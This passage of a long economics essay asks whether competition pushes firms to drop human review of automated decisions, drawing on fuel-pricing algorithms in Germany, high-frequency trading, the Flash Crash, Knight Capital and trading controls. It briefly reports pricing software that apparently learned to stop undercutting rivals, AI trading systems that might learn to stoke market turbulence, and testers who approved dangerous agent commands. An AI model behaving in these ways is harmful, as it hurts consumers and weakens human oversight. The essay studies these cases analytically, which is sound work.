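y is 1 if insurer i drops review in year t and 0 if it doesn't. R is the share of its rivals' business that was already automated a year earlier, and S is what the insurer would save by dropping review. μₖ captures anything permanent about market k, τₜ captures anything that affects all markets in year t, and e is everything else.

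The coefficient on R corresponds to b in the four-parameter model. If it is 0.35 and the automated share of an insurer's rivals rises from 20 to 40 percent, the insurer becomes 7 percentage points more likely to drop review that year. The terms γS, μ and τ together correspond to m. τ correctly captures a change that reaches every customer at once, such as Anthropic's new default for Claude Code.

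Separate terms for each market and each year don't account for a vendor's discount in one region, because it affects one market in one year. The standard remedy is to add a term for each market in each year. But if all the insurers in a market are the same size, those that still review claims face the same share of automated rivals, R, so the effect of R can't be separated from the new terms. The remedy works only if insurers in the same market have different rivals, for instance because some also operate elsewhere.

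Using last year's figure for rivals doesn't solve the problem either. If a vendor sells to large insurers first and to small ones a year later, the small insurers will seem to follow the large ones even if they ignore what the large ones do. And an insurer that drops review because it expects its rivals to do so next year will look as if it acted independently.

The saving S is hard to measure because only the insurer knows how many mistakes its adjusters catch. Errors in S will probably make the estimate of b too high, since rivals tend to have similar savings and their behavior therefore carries information about the insurer's own saving that the measured S misses. Even a perfect estimate of b would not distinguish insurers that copy a rival because they are losing customers from those that copy it because its experience was encouraging.

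The regression can also miss the effect of competition. In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms in more crowded markets automate more but don't react to one another, so the estimate of b would be zero and μ would include the effect of competition. A test therefore has to compare markets with different numbers of competitors as well as firms with different rivals.

### Telling managers what their rivals are doing

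Researchers can create an instrument by changing what managers believe about competitors. Harvard's D3 institute describes an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms. The researchers asked managers what share of competitors used AI or robots, then told a random half of them the true figure for firms of their size in their sector. Most managers had guessed far too low. Because the researchers chose who got the figure at random, a tax break or a labor shortage can't explain a difference between the two halves.

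Each percentage-point increase in the share of competitors that managers expected to adopt robots raised their own planned adoption by 0.735 points. The researchers found no significant effect for AI, though they couldn't rule out a modest one.

A follow-up on AI investment, registered as *Innovation Across Borders*, gave firms two figures, one for firms of the same size and sector in their own country and one for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy. This time, beliefs about domestic competitors did affect expected AI investment. Each extra percentage point in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest raised its own expected investment rate by 0.57 points, while beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect.

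If 0.57 were the β of the two-insurer example, rivalry would more than double the effect of any independent reason to automate, since 1/(1 − 0.57) is about 2.3. The difference between domestic and foreign firms also fits rivalry, because domestic firms are more likely to compete for the same customers. But domestic firms also work under the same laws and in the same language, so their choices are better evidence of whether AI would be profitable. According to UCLA Anderson Review, firms that had overestimated others' adoption generally didn't change their plans. Managers who were investing out of fear should have scaled back when they learned that fewer competitors had invested than they thought, although firms may find it hard to withdraw from existing plans.

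These results concern plans, which firms may not carry out. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation changed employers' beliefs and their intentions to adopt AI, but had no detectable effect on whether they advertised jobs over the following months. The estimate was precise enough to rule out moderate or large effects.

Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for longer. He randomly gave managers information about either documented productivity gains from AI or adoption in their industry. Both kinds of information made managers more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Where the respondent had a lot of authority, the firm was more likely to be using AI a year later. So news about competitors can lead to adoption partly by persuading managers that the technology works.

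Menkhoff did find more direct signs of competition. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it too. Competitive pressure of this kind could make an insurer's adjusters unaffordable. But firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business, which would be surprising if they felt threatened.

### Who installed cash machines first

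Before AI, economists studied rivalry through the order in which firms adopted a technology. Cash machines suited this well because each bank had a recorded adoption date and a known set of local competitors. The machines also took over a small decision that tellers used to make, whether to pay a customer.

Hannan (1987) used the same hazard models that can measure firm survival, with adoption as the event instead of closure, and found that a bank without cash machines was more likely to adopt them once its rivals had. A positive b predicts this pattern, but the pattern could also arise if the banks in a prosperous suburb all had customers who wanted the machines.

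*Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* gives another reason for banks to adopt cash machines at different times. A cash card is more useful if it works in many places, so a bank with many branches gains more from installing machines, and banks with more branches did adopt earlier. If several banks with large branch networks compete in the same cities, they will adopt at about the same time even without reacting to each other. The number of branches therefore belongs in S, and a researcher who leaves it out could mistake its effect for rivalry.

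*Rivalry, Market Structure and Innovation* (He, 2015) uses the dates on which banks released mobile banking apps in Apple's iTunes Store between 2008 and 2012. Banks were more likely to release an app after local rivals had, and the result held when instrumental variables were used to deal with shared causes. The effect was strongest in concentrated markets, where banks compete on service more than on price. This suggests that b depends on how firms compete, so an estimate from banking may not apply to motor insurance, where many customers choose the cheapest policy.

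An app also attracts customers in a way that removing an adjuster may not, because customers can see that a bank has no app but usually can't see whether anyone checked their insurance claim. A rival insurer's decision to drop review therefore affects customers only through premiums and the speed of payment.

### Competition can speed up adoption or slow it down

Another approach is to compare markets with more and less competition. Yu and colleagues suggest that large firms, especially in technology, adopt AI partly because they face more competitive pressure. They also point out that large firms can spread the fixed costs of adopting AI over more revenue, which would explain the same pattern even if they had no rivals.

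Theorists disagree about whether competition should speed up or delay adoption. Hoppe's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* surveys models in which firms competing for the same customers choose when to adopt. A firm gains by waiting if the technology is getting cheaper, but may lose by waiting if the benefits go to whoever moves first. A monopolist can wait without a rival moving first, but it also keeps more of the savings when it adopts.

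Rivalry can even make b negative. Suppose claims software costs an insurer $800,000 a year and saves $10 on each of 100,000 claims, for a net gain of $200,000. If a competitor automates first and takes 30 percent of the insurer's customers, the software would save only $700,000 and is no longer worth buying. The competitor's automation has therefore led the insurer to keep its adjusters. Competition in this case works entirely through selection, as customers move to the automated firm, and a researcher who looked only for firms copying each other would conclude that competition didn't matter.

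The banking evidence mostly links concentration with earlier adoption. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) found that banks were more likely to install cash machines if they were large or operated in concentrated local markets. *Digital disruption and market structure* (Lyons and Zhu, 2024) found that banks in EU countries between 1997 and 2018 introduced internet banking earlier in more concentrated markets. Both results count against the simple prediction that more competitors mean more automation, though neither technology was mainly a way to remove human checks.

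Adoption also affects concentration. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks had some success using cash machines to win customers from competitors. Concentration rose when large banks adopted and tended to fall when small ones did. Researchers therefore need a change in competition that is unrelated to the technology. A merger between two national insurers would be one, since it removes a competitor only in the regions where both were active.

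Chinese imports provided a change of this kind for manufacturers. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They found that European firms facing more Chinese competition invested more in technology, and that employment moved toward technologically advanced firms. These two effects, change within firms and selection between them, were about equal in size and together accounted for about 14 percent of Europe's technology upgrading from 2000 to 2007. But David Autor and colleagues later found that US manufacturers facing more Chinese competition produced fewer patents. Both studies measure the response to cheap competitors in general, not to competitors that have automated.

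Organizations without competitors are a natural comparison, but they differ in other ways. Nancy Rose and Paul Joskow, in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (1990), studied US electric utilities, which were local monopolies. Investor-owned utilities adopted new generating technology earlier than publicly owned ones. Competition can't explain this, because neither kind had competitors. If a private insurer drops review before a state-owned one, the reason may likewise be its owners' interest in profit rather than pressure from competitors. A private monopoly is therefore a better comparison for a competitive private firm than a government agency is.

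### Gasoline prices in Germany

Gas stations give the clearest evidence so far of what happens when competitors hand the same kind of decision to software. German stations must report each price change to a federal office within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018, when AI-based pricing software became widely available. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), write in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that, according to the software's developers, most customers let it run without human intervention. If so, adopting the software usually means both delegating the pricing decision and dropping human review.

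Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They looked at how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. If at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. This gave 3,323 adopters, over half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017.

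Adopters were already in denser areas and had more competitors, so a simple comparison of margins would have been misleading. The researchers instead used adoption among a brand's other stations as an instrument. A brand may train its stations and pay part of the cost of new technology, and it decides this nationally, regardless of conditions around any one station. For each additional 10 percentage points of adoption among its brand's other stations, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to have adopted.

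The table shows the estimated change in average margin, which is the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price. Each market is one postal code.

| Stations or market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 cents per liter, about 9% |
| Adopters with no competitor in the market | No significant change |
| Adopters with competitors | +0.9 cents per liter, about 11% |
| Two-station markets, one station adopts | No significant change |
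| Two-station markets, both stations adopt | +3.2 cents per liter, about 38% |

Assad and colleagues conclude that the software raised margins by weakening competition. If it had just been better at predicting demand or following wholesale prices, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. After both stations had adopted, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its increases, so a station gained little by undercutting its neighbor. Most of the rise in margins came a year or more after the second station adopted, which fits simulations in which pricing algorithms take a long time to learn not to undercut each other.

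The estimated effect changed between versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose 28 percent for two adopters. Clark and Ershov, summarizing the final version, give an average increase of roughly 15 percent for all adopters and almost 40 percent where every station in a small market adopted. The final version used partly different signs of adoption, such as how a station's prices responded to crude oil and the weather. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), also covers markets with three stations, where margins again rose only if all of them adopted.

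The main weakness is that nobody has confirmed which stations used the software. A trade magazine reported that one vendor, a2i, was selling it in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. The largest effect also comes from only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets. Still, the researchers got similar results with other definitions of a market and of adoption, and it is hard to think of another reason why margins would rise only where both stations had changed their behavior.

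This is almost the reverse of what competitive delegation models describe. The German stations earned more once they had all delegated, so their managers would have no reason to want a rule requiring people to set prices. Drivers were worse off. A researcher who saw all the stations in a town delegate pricing might mistake it for an arms race, even though the software had reduced competition.

The study's counts also show that joint adoption is weak evidence of competitive pressure. Of the two-station markets, 780 had no adopter, 390 had one, and 69 had a second station that adopted after the first. In about 30 more, both stations adopted in the same month. About 23 percent of the stations in these markets adopted. If each had decided independently at that rate, both would have adopted in about 68 markets, compared with about 99 in the data. Rivalry could explain the additional 31 or so,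 but so could reliable local internet, or researchers could have mistaken a station's reaction to its competitor for adoption.

The same counts give a rough upper limit on b. In 459 markets one station adopted first, and by the end of 2018 the other had followed in 69 of them, or 15 percent. If the first station adopted in mid-2017 on average, about 10 percent of the remaining stations switched each year. All of them faced a fully automated rival, so this rate equals m + b, and b can't be more than about 0.10. Counting the 30 same-month markets as very fast followers would raise the limit to about 0.14. Both limits are well below the 0.35 in the earlier example, though the cost of new equipment may have delayed some stations that wanted to follow.

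Assad and colleagues also ran a test of their method that bears on b. They replaced each station's own brand with the brand of another station in its market and found no effect. If stations had been following their rivals closely, a rival brand's support for the software should have made them more likely to adopt it.

Margins didn't change significantly at stations that kept setting prices themselves when a competitor adopted. However, the data don't include sales volumes, so they can't show whether those stations lost customers. Employment fell at French manufacturers when their competitors bought robots, so margins alone can't show whether not adopting is safe.

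### Which results would favor rivalry

The brand design could be adapted to human review. Suppose the headquarters of an international insurance group tells all its motor insurance subsidiaries to pay windshield claims without human review. The order applies to each subsidiary but not to its local competitors. A researcher could see whether those competitors drop review sooner than similar insurers elsewhere, and whether they lose customers before they do. Adding private monopolies that can buy the same software to the comparison would show whether competition matters in some other way.

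| When only a firm's rivals automate | Private monopolies with the same software | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It loses customers, then drops review | Keep review longer | Competitive pressure |
| It drops review without losing customers | Drop review about as fast, if they hear of others' results | Copying a method that works |
| It doesn't react | Keep review longer | Competition works through the number of firms, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model |
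| It doesn't react | Drop review about as fast | Independent cost saving |
| It keeps review longer and shrinks | Either | Rivals' automation has made its own less worthwhile, and selection does the rest |

The study would need monthly sales as well as review rates, because the timing of lost customers distinguishes competitive pressure from copying. It would also need data on profits. If all the insurers earn more after dropping review and their customers pay more or receive less, the gasoline case is a better guide than any of the five rows.

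For now, modelers should try values of b from zero to about 0.3 a year. The upper end comes from the experiment on AI investment and assumes that firms carry out their plans in full over two years. The data from the German stations suggest 0.1 or less, and they deserve more weight because they record what firms did rather than what managers said they would do.

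## Algorithmic trading as a historical test

The German gas station study covers three years, which is too short to see which firms disappear or how regulators respond. Financial markets provide about thirty years of unusually good data on an intensely competitive business. In that time, software took over people's decisions about what to buy or sell, when, and at what price, although much of it followed fixed rules and wasn't AI in today's sense. Most orders now reach an exchange without a person checking them.

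### From trading floors to automated orders

Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealers' desks handled most trades. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a dealer who ran the auction in that stock and traded with his firm's money when buyers or sellers were scarce. In futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, traders shouted their orders across a pit.

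The most dramatic change came in futures on German government bonds. In the mid-1990s LIFFE, a London exchange with a trading floor, had most of this business. Its Frankfurt rival, now called Eurex, had no floor and matched orders by computer. By the end of 1998 almost all the trading had moved to Frankfurt, and by the end of 2000 LIFFE had closed its own floor. LIFFE automated after losing its customers, as we would expect if competitive pressure drove the change. But the collapse was fast in large part because traders, unlike motor insurance customers, want to use the same provider as everyone else. Once Frankfurt had a lead, everyone had a reason to follow.

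The change took longer in New York. According to the SEC's 2010 review of stock market structure, the NYSE handled 79 percent of trading in its own listed stocks in January 2005 and 25 percent in October 2009. The average time to complete a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. In the replicator equation, the NYSE's loss of share means that trading on other venues grew about 50 percentage points a year faster than trading on the NYSE. The studies of robots and AI hiring gave a σ of around 2.

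That figure can't be what the NYSE lost by keeping people involved, however, because the NYSE greatly expanded automatic trading in late 2006 and early 2007 and went on losing share. A rule change also helped its competitors. Rival exchanges often had to respect a better price posted on the NYSE, even if a person there took ten seconds to respond. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, protected only prices that were available immediately and automatically. The SEC thus removed a rule that had sheltered human intermediaries, as competitive delegation models predict, but it did so to improve competition between US exchanges, not because it feared losing business to countries with laxer rules.

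By 2015, when the Chicago exchange operator CME closed most of its futures pits, pit trading made up only 1 percent of its futures volume. The NYSE kept a small floor, which the pandemic closed on March 23, 2020. SIFMA (2020), the trade association of US securities firms, reported at the time that people in the market were asking whether the exchange would lose business. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch used the closure to test whether the remaining floor traders did anything useful. They found that trading costs, volatility and pricing errors rose without them, mostly around the opening and closing auctions, where the task is most complicated. So people lost nearly all of the routine business but kept a part in which they were still useful.

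### Why a tiny lead is worth paying for

Automation didn't end the rivalry between trading firms. It became a contest over speed, which Budish, Cramton and Shim modeled in 2015.

Suppose a trading firm offers to buy a share at $99.99 and to sell it at $100.01. It profits from the 2-cent gap, called the spread, when ordinary investors trade with it. Then the price of a related futures contract jumps in Chicago, and every professional can see that the share is now worth $100.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its outdated offer to sell at $100.01, while other firms send messages to buy at that price. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so whoever is first, even by a millionth of a second, gets the whole 4 cents.

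Suppose these races are worth $10 million a year and five equally fast firms each win a fifth of them, or $2 million. A faster cable costs $1 million a year. A firm that buys it alone wins every race and clears $9 million. If the other four have bought it, a firm clears $1 million by buying it too and wins nothing otherwise. Buying is therefore the best choice whatever the others do. All five buy, each still wins a fifth of the races, and each is $1 million worse off.

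The remaining profit attracts more firms. Let V be the yearly value of the races, N the number of fast firms, c the yearly cost of being fast, and I what a firm earns from ordinary investors through the spread. A firm that posts prices earns I but loses V(N − 1)/N to faster rivals, because it reacts first in only one race out of N. A firm that only races earns V/N. Firms can choose either role, so the two must pay equally well, which requires I = V. New firms enter until V/N = c. Together these conditions give

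I = V = Nc

In the example, N rises to ten, and firms spend the entire $10 million on equipment. Ordinary investors pay for it, because the firms that post prices widen the spread to cover their losses in races.

The race has no natural end in this model, because V depends on how often and how far prices jump, which faster cables don't change. Budish and colleagues checked this with one type of trade, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical price discrepancy lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed.

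They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price. Being a microsecond faster would almost never matter, so firms would have to compete on price. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, they added that firms would then have no incentive "to trade off code robustness for speed". This trade-off is the model's closest link to human review, because any check on an order takes time, even one that software performs, and a firm that runs the check loses the race to a firm that skips it.

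Each firm buys the cable whether or not its rivals have bought it, so this kind of competition would not show up in an estimate of b. The same is true in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs.

### One race a minute

Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, not whether anyone else competed for the same trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their sample has 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

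| Measure, for the 100 largest UK stocks unless noted | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms (full sample) | 82% |
| Fall in investors' trading costs if races ended (full sample) | 17% |

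A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in a race. Even traders who would prefer to review their orders in a race cannot do so and still win.

The 17 percent is the cost of races divided by the spread. Profits from racing equal 0.53 hundredths of a percent of trading outside races, and the average spread is slightly over 3 hundredths. An investor who buys £100,000 of shares therefore loses about £5 to racing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these small losses add up to around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. This total is much less certain than the London figures, since it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. Races' share of volume also depends on how a race is defined, rising from 22 to 44 percent if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart count as part of the same race.

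Investors still pay less to trade than they did when people ran the market. Aquilina and colleagues write that automation has on the whole clearly reduced the cost of trading, and that most of the decline came early, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Replacing the specialist with a computer probably made sense with or without competition. The wasteful spending on ever-smaller speed advantages came mostly after software had taken over the decisions.

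### Who profited and who survived

Profits from fast trading fell as rivals caught up. The brokerage Rosenblatt Securities estimated that high-frequency traders (firms whose computers trade rapidly and hold positions only briefly) made about $5 billion from US stocks in 2009 and about $1 billion in 2012. But markets were also much calmer in 2012, with fewer price jumps to exploit, so competition can't explain the whole decline.

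The equipment also lost value. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost around $300 million and cut the round trip for data from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster, and the company was sold for $127 million in a deal that closed in 2018.

Many of the firms that lost this contest did not stay independent. LaBranche, one of the largest specialist firms on the NYSE, sold its NYSE business to Barclays for $25 million in 2010. Goldman Sachs paid more than $6 billion for a rival, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, in 2000, although that price included several other businesses. In 2014 Goldman sold the NYSE unit to an automated trading firm, reportedly for about $30 million. Automated firms also consolidated. GETCO, a pioneer of fast trading, merged with Knight Capital in 2013, and Virtu bought the combined company in 2017.

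The model's prediction that profits fall to zero fits the average firm better than it fits the winners. Six firms win four fifths of the London races, and Aquilina and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Baron and others in which relatively faster traders earned significantly more. Jane Street, one of the largest automated trading firms, had more than $20 billion of net trading revenue in 2024. Much of that came from slower and more complicated trades, where judgment about prices matters more than speed. Firms that couldn't win the races, or didn't want to enter them, could compete on these trades instead.

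Competitive delegation models also predict that firms would welcome a rule that stopped everyone at once. The record mostly contradicts this. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders said widespread latency arbitrage, the economists' name for these races, was "a myth". In 2016 the SEC approved IEX, an exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds to protect slower traders. When IEX later added a type of order with further protection, Citadel Securities, one of the biggest automated firms, sued the SEC to overturn its approval of the order type and lost in 2022. The firms that would gain most from a rule against racing have often left the business by the time anyone proposes one, and the firms that remain are good at winning the races.

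### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US stock indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. SEC and CFTC staff jointly wrote the standard account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, partly to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading among themselves raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 percent.

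At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. No person decided to pause trading, and five seconds was too short for anyone to think about it. The pause worked because it gave buyers' systems time to send orders.

People were also involved at several other points, with mixed results. The same fund group had made a similar sale earlier, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts then, compared with 20 minutes on May 6. This suggests that a little human judgment would have helped, although the market was also far more fragile on May 6.

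In the stock market, many trading firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could assess what was happening. This is the same kind of human review that the motor insurer's adjusters provide, but used only in emergencies. According to the report, the staff had to work out whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Quite a few firms left the market altogether. Others traded by hand but could cover only some of their stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

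The failure of the manual fallback is relevant to r, the rate of reversal. These firms had kept the right to return to human decisions, but they did not have enough people to make them at the volume software had created. An insurer that keeps three adjusters for emergencies after software takes over the work of 300 would have the same problem.

Some dispute that the mutual fund's program set off the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. Either way, the fund seems to have chosen its program more for convenience than in response to a competitor, so the crash is evidence of the danger of unreviewed decisions but little evidence of why firms stop reviewing them.

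### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents its collapse in unusual detail.

The NYSE was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote software to take part and began installing it on July 27. A technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the installation. When the market opened, orders for the new program activated the old code on the eighth server. That code no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Getting rid of them cost more than $460 million.

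Knight's staff had plenty of chances to intervene. Its systems sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, ran late when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. The company had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair it while it was trading, and in one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those too.

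More people watching the screen would probably not have saved Knight. The SEC suggested having a second technician check the installation, a review for which a person would have had days. It also suggested an automatic limit that blocked further orders, which would have removed the need for review during the 45 minutes when nobody could do it well.

The missing check looks like ordinary neglect, and competition doesn't obviously explain it. The SEC doesn't blame haste, though Knight may have hurried to be ready on the first day, since the NYSE got permission for its program on July 3, four weeks before the launch. Even in a hurry, Knight could have spared an hour of a second technician's time. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after using test data in live trading, and it had fixed that fault without considering whether its controls were adequate in general.

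Because of this neglect, outside investors had to rescue Knight within days, and less than a year later it had merged with GETCO. A panel of surviving brokers would leave Knight out and so overstate σ.

### From approving orders to setting limits

Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading clients send unchecked orders straight to exchanges in the broker's name. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" made up 38 percent of US stock trading in 2009. Clients wanted it because checks slowed their orders down, and a broker that insisted on checks risked losing the client. This is the best example in finance of what Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues, fear, although the checks were automatic.

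The SEC ended the practice with its market access rule, adopted in November 2010. Every broker must run automatic checks that block orders above set limits on price, size, credit or capital, and its chief executive must certify the controls each year. Since the rule applies to all brokers, none can win clients by skipping the checks. Some of the industry supported the change. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by Knight, backed the SEC's proposal and warned of traders reaching the market "with insufficient real-time risk management controls". Knight later became the first firm the SEC punished for breaking the rule, with a $12 million penalty, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

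Trading pauses had a similar problem, because an exchange that stopped alone mostly sent its business elsewhere. During the Flash Crash the NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a stock whose price moved too fast, but other exchanges could keep trading the same stock. Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for "deep breath mechanisms" and a more standardized way of halting trading. From June 2010 a sharp move in a large stock stopped trading in it on every US exchange. Since 2013 exchanges have also had to reject trades outside a moving band around each stock's recent price, and a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

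European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 regulate in more detail how firms design and run their software. A person chosen by senior management must authorize each new trading algorithm or major change to an existing one. Firms must test their algorithms, monitor them in real time with alerts that appear within five seconds, and have a kill switch that cancels all outstanding orders at once.

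| Control | What stops a bad order | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization of a new algorithm | A person, before the software goes live | Whether to release it |
| Order limits | The broker's software, before the order reaches the exchange | How high to set the limits |
| Price bands and pauses | The exchange's software, during trading | The thresholds, and how to react during a pause |
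| Kill switch | Usually a person, after trouble starts | When to use it |
| Cancellation of trades | Exchange officials, afterwards | Which trades were clearly errors |

The reforms after 2010 did not bring back human review of individual orders, but they added other controls. A firm now needs human approval at stages that Knight left unchecked, and its software has to refuse orders that Knight's would have sent. The review rate does not reflect these controls, so a study of delegation should also record how many decisions a limit blocks, who can change the limit, and how often they do.

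These controls can fail or backfire. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* says the Bank of England thought pauses on CME might have amplified a crash in the pound in October 2016. Limits also help only if people can't override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went through after he dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and he didn't have to read them. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he canceled the order. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands in much the same way.

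The rules have held up better than the pessimistic account suggests, though not everywhere. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed requirements for automated futures trading, including access to firms' source code. The industry objected strongly, and in 2020 the CFTC dropped the proposal in favor of general principles. I know of no major market that has returned to unchecked access, even though removing the checks would save fast traders time.

 

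### What regulators find about AI

Trading firms now also use AI that learns from data. In 2023 the Dutch markets regulator reported that most of the trading algorithms it examined at firms trading with their own money used machine learning. A 2024 survey of the whole UK financial sector by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only 2 percent as fully autonomous. Both findings predate the current generation of AI agents, and the second relies on firms' own descriptions. Still, conventional trading software sends orders all day without approval, which suggests that firms are more cautious about handing decisions to systems they can't easily predict.

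In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems might learn that turbulent markets are profitable and act to increase the turbulence. It also worried that firms relying on the same few models could all sell at once. The committee had not found that either had happened. If either did, order limits would give little protection, because each order could be a normal size and at a sensible price.

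### Where trading differs from other industries

A trading firm learns within seconds or days whether its software makes money, and it measures the result in dollars. An insurer may take months to discover that its software has refused a valid claim, and if the customer gives up, the insurer may never find out. Selection should therefore work much more slowly in insurance, so the NYSE's lag of 50 percentage points a year behind its rivals cannot be used to estimate σ for insurers.

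Trading software performs one narrow task, so a limit on price or size catches many of the worst mistakes. A limit that catches an unfair refusal of an injury claim is harder to write, because the refusal may look like any other. Exchanges can cancel absurd trades the same evening, but an insurer can't undo the three months a patient went without treatment.

Who loses money when automation fails may matter most. Knight lost its own money, which gave every other broker a strong reason to install better controls even without a rule. When an insurer's software wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears most of the loss, and the insurer may profit. Competition is then less likely to discourage careless automation, which leaves more of that task to regulators.

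Financial regulators are better equipped than those in most industries. They can demand a record of every message and stop a whole market instantly, but there are still gaps in what they can see. After the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), The DESK pointed out that CME could see most US Treasury trading in both the cash and futures markets, while no regulator could.

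## Whether oversight rules converge across governments and AI developers

The last step in the competitive delegation argument predicts that governments will loosen their oversight rules for fear of losing business to laxer countries, and that AI developers will loosen their own safety policies for fear of falling behind less careful rivals. Financial regulators did the opposite after 2010, when they tightened the rules on unchecked trading orders and mostly kept them tight. A test of the prediction has to measure whether rules loosen separately from whether they become more alike. People who expect loosening often expect both, but rules can also become more alike by getting stricter, or all get looser while staying as different as before.

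### Spread, catching up and direction

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure convergence by how far the standard deviation of countries' policies falls between two dates. They measure its direction by the change in the average.

Suppose four countries regulate how motor insurers handle injury claims, and a researcher scores each country's rule from 0 to 4:

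- 0: there is no rule.
- 1: the insurer must tell customers that software made the decision.
- 2: customers can ask a person to reconsider afterwards.
- 3: a person must check every refusal before it takes effect.
- 4: a person must check every decision before it takes effect, including payments.

The table shows the starting scores and three possible outcomes ten years later.

| | Start | Laggards catch up | Race to the bottom | Everyone loosens |
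|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Country B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Country C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Country D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Change per extra point at the start | | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Countries that require human review | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

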